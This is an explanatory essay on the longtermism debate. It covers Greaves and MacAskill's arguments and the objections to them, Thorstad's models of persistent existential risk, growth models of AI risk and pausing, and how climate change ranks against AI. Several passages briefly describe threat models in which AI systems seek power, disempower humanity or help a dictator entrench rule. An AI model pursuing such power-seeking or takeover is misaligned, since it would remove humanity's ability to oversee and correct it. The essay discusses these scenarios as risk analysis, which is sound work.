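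Greaves and MacAskill also consider the objection that people in the Middle Ages who wanted to improve the far future might have tried to spread Christianity, perhaps by force, because they could not have foreseen how much science would matter. Greaves and MacAskill reply that a decision can be reasonable given what a person knows, even if a better-informed person would choose differently. We can allow for our own ignorance by reserving some probability for possibilities we haven't thought of.

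That may defend the medieval planners' rationality, but it doesn't undo the harm to the people they attacked. If we might be badly wrong about the far future, we have a strong reason not to hurt anyone based on our predictions. A mistaken holy war kills people, while the only loss from a mistaken donation to asteroid research is money.

A related complaint is that the probabilities are arbitrary. Greaves and MacAskill answer by working out how pessimistic we would have to be for the AI example to fail. If the future holds only 10¹⁴ people, the risk of an AI catastrophe is 0.001%, and $1 billion would reduce that risk by only 0.001% of its size, then $100 would save 0.001 lives, fewer than it would save if spent on bednets. They consider that combination of beliefs unreasonable, though they admit others disagree. Their calculation addresses doubts about how much good the money does, but it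 assumes the spending helps, so it doesn't address doubts about whether the money might do harm instead.

Greaves and MacAskill also reply that if we don't know what would help, we could pay for research to find out, or invest the money until a good opportunity arises. To refute strong longtermism, a critic would have to show that no such research or later opportunity is likely to be worthwhile. This reply is a good reason to study the far future, but it offers little support for spending heavily now on any particular plan to improve it.

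### People who may never exist

A third objection comes from the person-affecting view, which holds that we have no duty to create happy people. The calculations for asteroids and pandemics get nearly all their value from lives that would otherwise never begin, so on this view only the much smaller benefit to people who will exist anyway counts.

AI might affect how well future people live as well as how many there are, as Greaves and MacAskill also argue in their chapter with Thornley. They describe a dictator who uses advanced AI to take over the world. AI police prevent rebellion, an AI army removes the threat of a coup, and the dictator eventually hands power to an AI system with the same goals. Since software can be copied indefinitely, the regime might last as long as civilisation does. Billions of people could live under it, so preventing it would matter even if we had no reason to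 make the population larger.

This reply defends only part of the case for AI safety. The paper's estimate of 100 lives or more per $100 covers every AI catastrophe at least as bad as extinction. Someone who holds the person-affecting view would have to subtract the future lives lost to extinction, and the paper gives no separate estimate for catastrophes that humanity survives.

The non-identity problem also arises here, because a free future and a dictatorship would contain different people. On strict versions of the person-affecting view, neither future is better for anyone. Greaves and MacAskill regard this as a reason to reject those versions. They argue that if we owed nothing to people whose existence depends on our policies, governments would have no duty to protect later generations from warming, a position they call "clearly incorrect". In defending strong longtermism, they therefore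 assume that governments must act on climate change.

Some people reject the person-affecting view but still deny that adding happy people is very valuable. Average utilitarians, for instance, think a world is better when its average welfare is higher. Suppose ten billion people each have a welfare of 1 and nobody else exists. We can either raise everyone to 2 or create new people with a welfare of 1.5. Average utilitarians would prefer to help the existing people, however many new people we could create.

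Tarsney and Thomas (2020) show in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* that this changes once we count everyone our choice doesn't affect, including animals and people who lived in the past. Suppose there are also 10¹⁵ animals with an average welfare of zero. Raising the welfare of ten billion people from 1 to 2 then barely changes the average, while creating a trillion people at 1.5 raises it about 150 times as much. When the unaffected population is large enough, average utilitarians must therefore care about the number of future people almost as total utilitarians do, if those people live better than the existing average. This reply doesn't persuade anyone who holds the person-affecting view.

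### Rights and fair treatment

The critics discussed so far question how much good we can do for the far future. Others accept that the good may be enormous but deny that it justifies sacrificing people now.

One version starts from the thought that we shouldn't let someone die to give other people lollipops, however many would get one. Some philosophers conclude that small benefits to many people can't add up to outweigh a large benefit to one person. A donation to AI safety gives each future person only a tiny chance of a better life, while treating a sick child may save that child's life.

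Greaves and MacAskill reply that this reasoning would excuse too much. A British man who refused to fight in the Second World War could have said that his service would make almost no difference to any particular person, and people could say the same about voting or cutting their carbon emissions. The comparison is helpful but incomplete because, as Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge in a footnote, nobody in these examples gives up the chance to save many identifiable people.

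The objection that small chances don't count also applies to bednets. Greaves and MacAskill noted in 2019 that a charity must hand out many hundreds of nets to save one life, so each recipient has only a small chance of benefiting. If small chances don't count, we should prefer projects that help particular people, such as cash payments to poor families, over both bednets and AI safety.

Another version is that some present people have a claim of justice on us, which charity to others can't cancel. In Current Affairs' *The Dangerous Ideas of "Longtermism" and "Existential Risk"*, the critic Émile Torres objects that longtermists overlook how colonialism and exploitation helped make countries poor. If rich countries owe poor ones compensation, they can't simply ask where the money would do the most good. A man who owes his neighbour £500 has to pay her even if a charity would make better use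 of it.

Greaves and MacAskill think their main examples avoid this problem, because someone who chooses between charities or careers doesn't usually violate anyone's rights. They say the same of society's spending, but this is less convincing, because a government has made promises to its citizens and to other countries, and may have to repair damage it has caused. In their argument, the duty to put the far future first doesn't apply when a choice would break a serious constraint, but they don't say whether failing to pay compensation would break one.

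In the 2019 version of their paper, Greaves and MacAskill argued that when the stakes are very high, moral constraints and people's freedom to favour their own interests "tend to be outweighed". They were more careful in the 2021 version, limiting their argument to cases without serious constraints and allowing that some acts, such as torture, might always be wrong.

They also ask whether strong longtermism could justify an atrocity. If the French Revolution made the world more democratic in the long run, did that justify the guillotine? They answer that it takes far more than good expected results to justify breaking such a serious constraint, and that there is almost always another way to do a similar amount of long-term good. France could have become a liberal democracy without the Terror. The first reason is stronger, because the second is a prediction, and people about to do something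 terrible for a great cause seldom think they have an alternative.

### An extra dollar and the people alive now

Greaves and MacAskill calculate what an additional $100 would achieve, given what everyone else already spends. Existing spending matters because the benefits fall as cheap opportunities run out. NASA's Spaceguard Survey, which had tracked most of the large asteroids near Earth by 2012, saved an estimated 500 million expected lives per $100 on their main population estimate. Finding the remaining asteroids would save 300,000 per $100. On their smallest population estimate, the original survey still saved more lives per $100 than bednets do, but further searching would save far fewer.

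Greaves and MacAskill ask whether strong longtermism would still be true if the world already spent 10% of its income on the best long-term projects, and answer, "We aren't sure." Part of their case for AI safety in 2021 was that hardly anyone funded it. Greaves and Tarsney point out that the standard arguments therefore support more spending on a few risks at present levels of funding, but don't establish the much broader view that many longtermists and their critics have in mind, on which the far future decides nearly every choice.

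Greaves and MacAskill's argument about an extra $100 also does not give permission to harm people, but their claim about value does not rule out harmful actions. Their proof that the near-best options overall are near-best for the far future excludes options that do net harm in the near term. They exclude these options to make the proof work, without claiming that they are always worse. An action that killed a thousand people could still be the best option if it did enough good later. Excluding only net harm also leaves in options that injure some people but benefit others more. Only the moral constraints in the argument about duty rule such actions out, so the argument gives anyone who accepts the claim about value but rejects those constraints no reason to rule them out.

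The protection against abandoning people is weaker still, because the paper measures benefits against a situation in which the money is wasted. Suppose a government moves $4 million from bednets to AI safety, and a thousand people die whom the nets would have saved. Nobody is worse off than if the money had been wasted, so the transfer causes no "near-future harm" in the paper's sense.

Torres illustrates the same problem with two buttons. One saves a million living people, and the other makes it a millionth of one percentage point more likely that 10¹⁴ future people will exist. On the paper's assumptions, the two are equally valuable, so Torres says that Greaves and MacAskill would have to toss a coin. With their main estimate of 10²⁴ future people, the second button would be worth ten quadrillion lives, and under their argument about duty, they would have to press it unless the million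 people had a right to be rescued. They could correctly answer that real choices about donations rarely look like this, but that doesn't tell us what to do when one does.

Far-future reasoning can also change which people we help today. In 2019, Greaves and MacAskill described a donor choosing between two countries in which to treat children for parasitic worms. Her money would treat more children in one country, but the other's economy is growing faster. The benefits there would multiply over time, so she might do more good by treating fewer children. Beckstead went further in his 2013 doctoral thesis, in a passage that Current Affairs reproduces. He found it plausible that saving a life in a rich country is substantially more important than saving one in a poor country, other things being equal, because richer countries produce more innovation. Neither choice obviously violates anyone's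 rights, so the limits in the 2021 paper would not rule out either choice.

Greaves and MacAskill accept that morality might limit how much we must sacrifice for the future, but they think rich societies are nowhere near that limit. They don't set a minimum that we owe to people alive now. Without one, a government can't use their argument to decide how much of its health or climate budget it may move to long-term projects. The argument is much more useful for deciding how to spend money that would otherwise go on luxuries, because using that money to search for asteroids doesn't deprive anyone of a bednet.

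## David Thorstad's recalculation when danger persists

Greaves and MacAskill's largest figures assume that humanity survives the dangers of this century and of thousands of later ones. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad asks how valuable it is to prevent a catastrophe now if the later dangers are just as bad. Many longtermists think the present dangers are very bad. Ord, for example, puts the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. Thorstad argues that high estimates like this, which seem to make prevention more valuable, often make it less valuable, because a species in constant danger probably has a short future.

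Thorstad's objection is unusual because he accepts, for the sake of argument, that additional happy lives are good and that we should compare options by expected value. He disputes only how long humanity is likely to survive.

### What one safer century is worth

Thorstad starts with a simple model that he takes from Ord. Every century of human life has the same value, v, and carries the same risk of extinction, r. Humanity gets through one century with probability 1 − r, through two with probability (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore:

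v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

If r is one in six, the future is worth only five centuries. If r is 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Now suppose we cut this century's risk by a fraction f and leave later risks as they are.

- The chance of surviving this century rises by f × r.
- If humanity survives, it gets this century, worth v, and the future after it, worth v(1 − r)/r. Together these are worth v/r.
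- The gain is f × r × v/r, which is f × v.

The value of cutting the risk by a given fraction doesn't depend on r, the size of the risk. If r is one in six and f is 10%, the risk falls from 16.7% to 15%, which raises humanity's chance of surviving by one in 60. Survivors can expect six centuries' worth of value, so the reduction is worth a sixtieth of that, or a tenth of a century. Halving a 20% risk is worth exactly as much as halving a 2% risk, because the expected future is proportionally shorter when the risk is larger.

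If ten billion people live in each century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth a billion lives. That is a huge benefit, but it is far smaller than the 170 trillion or so lives that the same cut would save on Bostrom's deliberately low figure of 10¹⁶ future lives. Even removing this century's risk entirely is worth no more than one century of lives. A project that cuts the risk by a trillionth of its size saves a hundredth of a life, and Thorstad points out that lifting several people out of poverty may do more good.

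Constant danger also undermines premise 4. If every century carries a one-in-six risk, the expected number of future people is about 50 billion, so caution about AI cannot reduce that number by trillions.

Later centuries might be better than ours, with more people living longer and happier lives. The table shows Thorstad's results when he allows for this. Each entry is the value of cutting this century's risk by 10%, as a multiple of the present century's value.

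| How the value of a century grows | Risk of 20% per century | Risk of 0.2% per century |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| In proportion to time | 0.5 | 50 |
| With the square of time | 4.5 | 49,950 |
| With the cube of time | 60.5 | 75 million |

The last row describes a civilisation that spreads through space in every direction at a steady speed. Such growth can produce astronomical values, but mainly for people who think the risk is low. Assuming that our actions also protect later generations adds little. If the risk is 20% per century, cutting it by a tenth in every future century at once is worth only five-ninths of the present century's value.

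### The time of perils

The figures become astronomical again if the danger soon passes. The time of perils hypothesis, which writers often trace to the astronomer Carl Sagan, holds that existential risk is high now but will become very low if humanity survives the next few centuries.

Suppose the high risk r lasts for N centuries, including this one, after which the risk drops for good. Call the value of the safe future V. Thorstad shows that cutting this century's risk by f is then worth:

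f × v × [1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + f × r × (1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × V

The first part is the benefit during the dangerous period, which is never more than one century's value. The second part is the better chance of reaching safety. Our action saves humanity with probability f × r, humanity must then survive the other N − 1 dangerous centuries, and only after that does it collect V. With a 20% risk during the dangerous period, a 10% cut this century is worth the following number of present centuries:

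| Risk per century after the danger passes | 2 dangerous centuries | 10 dangerous centuries | 50 dangerous centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

Someone with a 20% chance of dying each day this weekend should do a lot to stay alive. But if the same daily risk lasted a whole year, they would almost certainly die whatever they did, and might do better to enjoy the time left.

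The later risk also has to be extremely low, about one in ten million per century for humanity to expect another billion years. If it is that low and there are two dangerous centuries, the 10% cut is worth about 160,000 centuries, and the case for putting the far future first is as strong as ever.

Pessimists think the risk is high because technology has become so powerful. Future technology will presumably be more powerful still, so they need some reason to expect the risk to fall.

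Ord hopes that humanity will become wiser as it matures, acquiring virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad replies that nobody has explained how these virtues would reduce the risk by a factor of thousands. China and India each contain more than 15% of the world's population, so a united humanity would have less than seven times as many people to protect as either country does. Institutions such as citizens' assemblies can make governments more patient, but voters might well reject a government much more patient than they are.

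Another suggestion is that people will settle other planets, so that no single disaster can kill everyone. This would protect well against asteroids and supervolcanoes. But most of the risk in the pessimists' estimates comes from engineered pandemics and AI, and Thorstad doubts that a few colonists on Mars could stop a machine able to take over the Earth. Distance might protect a civilisation spread over many light years, but spreading that far would take millennia, too long to keep the dangerous period short.

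AI itself might also end the danger. Bostrom has suggested that it could put civilisation under the control of a single entity capable of managing existential risks. Thorstad sets this argument aside in a footnote because it raises too many questions about AI for one paper. That omission is a large gap if his conclusion is applied to AI policy, since many people who fear AI most also expect it to be powerful enough to remove other threats. If they are right, the next few decades could decide whether humanity gets a long future, and getting AI right would be enormously important. That is a reason to build it carefully. It also favours building it quickly, but only if speed doesn't make failure more likely.

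### How confident must anyone be?

Some readers of Thorstad's argument think permanent danger is a stranger assumption than temporary danger. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, one commenter notes that existential risk must have been low for most of human history, or we wouldn't be here. If it is high now, the commenter sees no reason to think it is much more likely to stay high than to fall again. Another replies that risk could also rise and fall repeatedly, which over a long enough period is almost as deadly as constant danger.

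Longtermists don't have to be confident that the danger will pass. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of Thorstad, quotes Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to give a very high or very low probability to humanity surviving for a billion years. Suppose we give only a 1% chance to two dangerous centuries followed by near-perfect safety, and otherwise expect a 20% risk every century. Cutting this century's risk by 10% is then worth about 1,600 centuries, and almost all of that value comes from the 1% chance of lasting safety.

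To keep the value of prevention modest, Thorstad must therefore show that a safe, long future is extremely unlikely. In his paper, he shows only that the arguments for a time of perils are inconclusive. He answers in the forum discussion that risk would have to fall quickly and keep falling for humanity to have any chance of surviving indefinitely, and that people who expect this should explain what would cause it. That is a fair request, and economists have tried to meet it.

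### Growing out of danger

In 2020, Leopold Aschenbrenner, then at Columbia University, published a model in which economic growth eventually makes society safer. As people get richer, each additional purchase adds less to their lives and they have more to lose by dying, so a rich society spends a larger share of its income on protection. Aschenbrenner concluded that we may now be advanced enough to destroy ourselves but not yet rich enough to spend much on preventing it. Existential risk would then rise and later fall, a pattern called a Kuznets curve, which some economists think pollution also follows as a country develops.

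Faster growth would make the next years more dangerous but bring the safe years closer. Aschenbrenner summarised the idea in *The Risks of Stagnation*: "it is growth that leads to safety". This is the best formal support for the claim that caution can harm the future, because it answers the longtermist case for safety on its own terms. Speed would be valuable because it made survival more likely, even if a few years' delay did little other harm.

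Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for a time of perils, but he has several doubts. In the model, danger comes from consumption, whereas pessimists mostly worry about technology. Protective technology can be dangerous too, since a system that deflects asteroids away from the Earth could also send one towards it. And countries tend to spend too little on global safety, because each hopes that others will pay.

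Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, rebuilt the model with technology as the source of danger. They start with state risk, the danger of living with a given level of technology. Suppose one level carries a 1% chance of catastrophe each year. A society that takes 20 years to move beyond it has an 82% chance of surviving, and one that takes 10 years has a 90% chance. A society that never moves beyond it will eventually be destroyed. They argue that going back to the technology of 1924 wouldn't help for long, because we would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the past century again.

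In their worked example, the risk of catastrophe is now 0.1% a year, technology improves by 2% a year, and humanity has about a 65% chance of surviving indefinitely. If all technology jumped ahead by ten years, that chance would rise by about 0.7 percentage points.

The result depends on several assumptions:

- There is a safe future to reach. If risk never falls towards zero, catastrophe is certain at any speed.
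- Safety is affordable. A society that kept its consumption fixed and spent all its extra wealth on protection would have to become safer.
- Wealth loses its appeal fast enough. Each doubling of consumption must add less to welfare than the one before, or even the best policy won't prevent an eventual catastrophe.
- Governments respond well, or at least not too badly, as the danger grows.
- All kinds of progress speed up together, including progress in safety.

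Several critics doubt the assumption about governments. In the forum thread *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a commenter on an early draft objected that fear of conquest can drive countries to build dangerous technology however rich they are. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) likewise treats a lack of coordination as a possible barrier to the fall in risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that a severe and lasting policy failure could reverse their result.

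They also show how much depends on the last assumption. In one of their examples, safety measures improve over time at a pace that new technology can't speed up. Humanity has a chance of surviving if dangerous technology advances slowly, but catastrophe becomes certain if it advances fast enough. People who want to slow AI down have a similar fear, that AI systems will improve faster than anyone can learn to control them.

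Even if all its assumptions hold, the model gives no reason to oppose regulating risky technologies. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say so themselves, because growth in their model brings safety largely by making people willing to accept strict rules. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) concludes from similar economics that richer societies should increasingly put safety ahead of growth. If advanced AI is as dangerous as many longtermists believe, rich countries may already have reached that point.

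### When AI is the danger

State risk describes nuclear weapons fairly well, because they threaten us for as long as they exist. Much of the danger from AI could instead come from creating a system more capable than any before it, a danger that Trammell and Aschenbrenner call transition risk. If each new system carries a fixed chance of disaster, building them all sooner doesn't change the total risk. If building several at once is more dangerous than building them one after another, building them faster increases the total. Stopping altogether would avoid the risks from later systems.

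In a newer version of their paper (December 2025), Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider both kinds of risk and conclude that the safest rate of technological growth is "typically positive and may easily be high". Web Smith, in the business commentary *Strategy* (2PM, 2026), takes this to mean that a pause "merely increases exposure time". But he also quotes the paper's statement that permanent stagnation can lower transition risk and that faster growth can raise it. The result is about technology as a whole, and a positive rate of growth is compatible with slowing one especially dangerous technology.

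Gan (2026) applies the distinction to AI in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. Running an existing system carries some risk each month, and moving to a stronger one carries a further risk that doesn't depend on how quickly the move happens. Delay by itself therefore makes AI slightly more dangerous, because it adds months of the first risk and leaves the second unchanged. It helps only if researchers use the time to make later systems safer.

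How much a delay helps depends on when it comes. Gan takes a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which AI goes from automating software engineering to outperforming top human experts in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A year's pause at the start, with safety research continuing, lowers that chance to 40%. If researchers learned nothing during the pause, the chance would rise only to about 76% on the same figures, because the early systems are much less dangerous than the later ones. A pause near the end would be far riskier, since the most dangerous systems would already be running.

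These figures show how the trade-off works, but they aren't evidence about real AI. The 75% is the forecasters' judgement, and Gan chose the productivity of safety research to match their estimate of 40%. Surveys of AI researchers give much lower estimates, typically 5% to 10%. Gan includes rival developers only as a limit on how long a delay can last.

Delaying AI would also prolong other dangers that it might have helped to remove. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's worked example, ten more years at today's level of risk would lower humanity's chance of survival by about 0.65 percentage points. By this estimate, a ten-year pause is worthwhile if it reduces the risk from AI by more than that. By Bostrom's 2003 arithmetic, a reduction of a millionth of one percentage point would have been enough. A pause therefore needs a much larger reduction in risk to be justified under the growth models,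 but the one Barnett rejects, which would last ten years and lower the risk by one percentage point, would still be worthwhile.

### Poverty, health and climate

If the danger persists, the comparison with bednets changes completely. Greaves and MacAskill's smallest estimate was 10¹⁴ future people. If the risk of extinction stays at one in six per century, preventing extinction this century saves about 60 billion lives in expectation. The table uses their estimates of what the money achieves and changes only the size of the future.

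| | Expected lives saved per $100 |
|---|---|
| Asteroid detection | 0.00000002 |
| Pandemic preparedness | 0.00001 |
| AI safety | 0.06 |
| Bednets | 0.025 |

AI safety still beats bednets, but by a factor of about two instead of thousands, and this depends on a guess that $1 billion would prevent 1% of AI catastrophes. If the true figure were 0.1%, bednets would be four times better. For pandemics, the table leaves out smaller outbreaks, which kill people now. Preventing those may be enough to justify the spending.

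Persistent danger hardly affects the case for work with benefits in the next century or two. If each century carries a one-in-six risk, humanity has a 69% chance of surviving for 200 years, so most of the expected benefit of cutting emissions remains. Humanity's chance of surviving for 10,000 years is about one in 80 million. Thorstad points out that we can give the distant future little weight without thinking that the people in it matter less, because we doubt that they will exist.

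A commenter in the forum discussion objects that this century may be a poor measure of what later ones could be worth, because humanity uses a tiny share of the Sun's energy and a future century might hold a billion times as much value as ours. Thorstad replies that even enormous future value matters less if we are very unlikely to achieve it, and that work on present problems can also have long-term benefits.

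Thorstad's doubts about AI risk complicate his argument. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, he questions whether AI systems would seek enough power to disempower humanity, which weakens the case for spending on AI safety. But if AI is less dangerous, humanity's future is probably longer, and by his formula preventing other catastrophes becomes more valuable. If the total risk were 1% per century instead of one in six, asteroid detection would save about 17 times as many lives, though still far fewer than bednets would.

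In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad allows that some efforts to prevent extinction may still be worth their cost for the sake of people alive today. He also has some sympathy with Ord's complaint that the world spends more on ice cream than on preventing existential catastrophes.

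## Climate change in longtermist risk rankings

Longtermists usually rank climate change well below AI as a threat to humanity's future. In the best-known ranking, from *The Precipice*, Ord gives climate change about a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years, and AI about a 1 in 10 chance. The gap seems to support premise 5, which holds that present harms are small compared with the far future, but estimates of existential risk leave out most of the harm that warming does. Some longtermists who accept a ranking like Ord's also want faster cuts in emissions.

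### What Ord estimated

| Source of risk | Chance of existential catastrophe in the next 100 years |
|---|---|
| Exploding star | 1 in 1 billion |
| Asteroid or comet | 1 in 1 million |
| Supervolcano | 1 in 10,000 |
| Natural pandemic | 1 in 10,000 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other risks from human activity | 1 in 50 |
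| Engineered pandemic | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen risks from human activity | 1 in 30 |
| AI that doesn't share human aims | 1 in 10 |
| All risks together | 1 in 6 |

In *#72*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020) asked Ord what these figures mean. He dates an existential catastrophe to the moment when humanity loses its long-term potential, even if the deaths come later. Warming that passed the point of no return in 2090 and destroyed civilisation in 2300 would therefore count as an existential catastrophe in 2090, while a famine that killed a billion people would not count as one if the survivors could rebuild.

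Ord's estimates also assume that people will respond to the dangers. If humanity continued to mostly ignore them, he would put the total risk at about one in three.

Most of the numbers are personal judgements. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes a caption in which Ord warns that each could easily be three times too high or too low. If so, AI could be anywhere from 11 to 900 times as dangerous as climate change. The essay suggests that even this range may be too narrow.

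### How he reached one in 1,000

Ord had expected to show fairly easily that climate change posed little existential risk. He found this harder than he had thought, because he couldn't firmly rule out several extreme possibilities:

- A runaway greenhouse effect, in which the oceans evaporate and the Earth becomes like Venus. One scientific paper found that carbon dioxide alone can't cause this, but a milder version that adds about 40°C is harder to exclude.
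- A huge release of carbon from permafrost, or from methane trapped in an ice-like substance on the seabed. Each store holds far more carbon than people have emitted so far, though scientists expect any large release to take centuries.
- Unexpectedly strong warming from ordinary emissions. Scientists then thought that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by 1.5 to 4.5°C, with a one-in-three chance that the true figure lay outside that range.

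Ord found no plausible way for warming to kill everyone or permanently end civilisation. In models with up to 20°C of warming, large areas remained habitable. When Wiblin said that most people would be dying in such a world, Ord agreed that it would be very bad.

Most of Ord's one in 1,000 estimate therefore comes from the possibility that scientists have missed something, so models in which humanity survives can't reduce it to zero. He draws a comparison with nuclear winter, the theory that smoke from burning cities could block sunlight and ruin harvests. Scientists proposed it only in the early 1980s, nearly 40 years after the first atomic bombs.

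In *The Precipice Revisited*, written almost four years after *The Precipice* came out, Ord writes that he thinks the risk from climate change has fallen. Emissions are no longer following the worst path used in climate projections, which Ord says is partly due to people's efforts to limit climate change. Scientists have also narrowed their estimate of the likely warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide to between 2.5 and 4°C, with a 95% chance that it is below 5°C. This narrower estimate reflects only better knowledge of a danger that was always smaller than people feared.

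Warming could also make other catastrophes more likely, for instance by straining relations between countries that need to cooperate on AI. Ord guesses that this indirect effect adds between 0.1 and 1 percentage points to total existential risk. He doubts that combinations of rare disasters contribute much, since two independent events with a 1% chance each have only a 1 in 10,000 chance of both happening. A small increase in a large risk matters more. If the strain of climate change raised AI risk from 10% to 11%, the increase would be ten times Ord's estimate of the risk from climate change itself.

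Even a one in 1,000 risk of extinction is large by longtermists' own arithmetic. With 10¹⁴ future people, the smallest of Greaves and MacAskill's estimates, it amounts to an expected loss of 100 billion lives. Someone who argues from the trillions of future people can therefore consistently say that AI matters more than climate change, but not that climate change matters little.

### MacAskill's yardstick

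MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* brought a similar ranking to a wider audience in 2022. According to *The Heavy Price of Longtermism*, a critical review in The New Republic, he treats AI and biological weapons as high extinction risks, but climate change and nuclear war as setbacks humanity would probably survive.

Schliesser (2022), in *On MacAskill's What We Owe the Future, Part 1*, quotes MacAskill on the effects of 7 to 10°C of warming. MacAskill expects that it would bring severe heat and drought to poor tropical countries, which have done least to cause climate change, and he calls this "a colossal injustice". But he finds it hard to see how such warming could lead directly to the collapse of civilisation.

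The book drew on John Halstead's long report *Climate change & longtermism* (2022). Halstead concluded that warming above 6°C had become less likely than people once thought. He argued that even extreme warming would not destroy world agriculture, though it would do great harm to the poorest countries. He also concluded that tipping points, thresholds beyond which a change such as the loss of an ice sheet keeps going by itself, would not cause human extinction.

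MacAskill wrote that even 15°C of warming would not take most regions past the temperature that kills crops. A reader commenting on Torres's *What "longtermism" gets wrong about climate change* (2022) objected that crops die at about 45 to 47°C, but 30 to 34°C at flowering time can destroy nearly the whole harvest. If that is right, MacAskill used the wrong threshold, and widespread famine could begin at much lower levels of warming. Even then, not everyone would necessarily starve, since farmers could change crops or move north.

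MacAskill nevertheless argues strongly for decarbonisation, the replacement of fossil fuels with energy sources that don't release carbon dioxide. In *William MacAskill*, a review of the book, Clover (2022) notes that MacAskill makes decarbonisation the standard for judging all longtermist action. Clean energy saves people from air pollution now and limits warming for later generations. MacAskill also wants to leave coal in the ground because the survivors of a nuclear war or a pandemic might need it to rebuild industry. That reason would hold even if warming posed no threat to civilisation.

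### Disasters that humanity survives

Torres thinks ranking dangers by existential risk makes mass suffering look minor. Torres's essay in Current Affairs starts from a remark by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds research on existential risk. Tallinn said climate change would not be an existential risk unless there was a runaway scenario. Torres agrees that a runaway scenario is unlikely, then lists what could happen without one, including lethal heatwaves, megadroughts, famines, mass migration and wars.

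Some longtermist writing invites the criticism. Bostrom wrote in 2002 that from the perspective of humankind as a whole, even the worst disasters in history were "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". The blog post *Longtermists are an existential risk* (2022) quotes Torres, who finds an "insouciant attitude about climate change" in MacAskill's book.

Torres also says that nobody can read this literature without coming away with a "rosy picture of the climate crisis". Another commenter on the article replies by quoting the works Torres criticises. 80,000 Hours writes that climate change could put millions of people into poverty and worsen other existential threats, and Halstead calls it "one of the most important problems in the world". These descriptions aren't rosy, but they don't answer Torres's main objection, because a person can describe suffering accurately and still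 give it too little weight.

A longer reply, *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism*, recommends separating disagreements about values, facts and terms. Much of the anger in this debate comes from terms. When longtermists say that climate change is "not an existential risk", they mean that humanity would eventually recover from it, but most people hear that it isn't very serious. Clearer language would help, and research could settle some of the facts. People who agreed on the terms and the facts might still disagree about whether to prevent a famine or slightly reduce the chance of extinction.

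The factual dispute is about how much anyone knows about extreme warming. *Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu, Depledge and colleagues, 2022) argues that researchers have neglected the worst cases. It says that reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, cover warming of 3°C or more less than its likelihood would justify. Its main concern is chains of events. For example, several major farming regions might lose their harvests in the same year, causing food prices to soar and governments already weakened by floods or debt to collapse or go to war. The paper proposes studying how warming could kill 10% or 25% of the world's population, as well as how it could cause extinction.

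Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie replied in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated* (2022) that scientists already pay too much attention to implausibly high emissions. Both sides may be right. Thousands of studies estimate what high emissions would do to crops, rivers or coastlines, but few examine whether governments could cope if all these problems came at once.

*Climate Endgame* gives good reasons to distrust a very low estimate of catastrophic risk, though it doesn't show that the risk is high. Ord is fairly open to the objection. He told Wiblin and Koehler that researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, where Kemp worked, think climate change is a much bigger existential risk than he does, largely because of its indirect effects. He added that few people had tried to work out how those effects would combine.

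### What current policies are likely to do

The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) reports each year on the gap between countries' emissions and their climate targets. Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026) reproduces the summary of the latest edition, from October 2026. Global emissions in 2025 were 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent (GtCO2e), a measure that converts other greenhouse gases into the amount of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect. According to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), emissions have grown by 0.8% a year since 2016, about half the earlier rate, but it is too soon to say whether they have stopped rising.

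| Scenario | Warming above pre-industrial levels |
|---|---|
| Current policies continue | 2.8°C by 2100, and rising afterwards |
| Countries keep all their pledges | 2.6°C by 2100 |
| Lowest overshoot that UNEP considers possible | Peak of 1.7–1.8°C, with an even chance of returning to 1.5°C by 2100 |

The best of these outcomes would require emissions to fall by 45% between 2025 and 2035, but the new pledges would cut them by only 11–15%. It would also require removing about 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air this century, roughly eight years of emissions at the present rate. Global Issues' *Global warming will breach 1.5°C* (2026) notes that the projections are worse than a year earlier because the United States left the Paris climate agreement and scientists revised their estimates of past emissions.

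Climate change is already killing people. Announcing the report, UN secretary-general António Guterres spoke of deadly floods, heatwaves and wildfires, and said that "those least responsible are suffering first and worst", according to Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026). In *The burden of heat-related mortality attributable to recent human-induced climate change* (2021), Vicedo-Cabrera and colleagues attributed 37% of heat deaths in 43 countries between 1991 and 2018 to human-caused warming, with estimates ranging from 21% to 76%.

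Estimates of future deaths from climate change vary widely. The World Health Organization expects about 250,000 additional deaths a year between 2030 and 2050 from malnutrition, malaria, diarrhoea and heat. *The mortality cost of carbon* (Bressler 2021) counts only deaths from changes in temperature and estimates 83 million by 2100 if the world warms by 4.1°C, or 9 million if it warms by 2.4°C. Current policies would lead to an outcome between the two, probably nearer the lower one.

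Economists disagree at least as much about the damage to incomes. *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon* (Barrage and Nordhaus, 2024) mostly combines studies of particular kinds of damage, and estimates that 3°C of warming would reduce world output by about 3%. *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change* (Bilal and Känzig, 2024) looks at what happened to the world economy after unusually hot years, and estimates that 1°C would reduce output by 12%.

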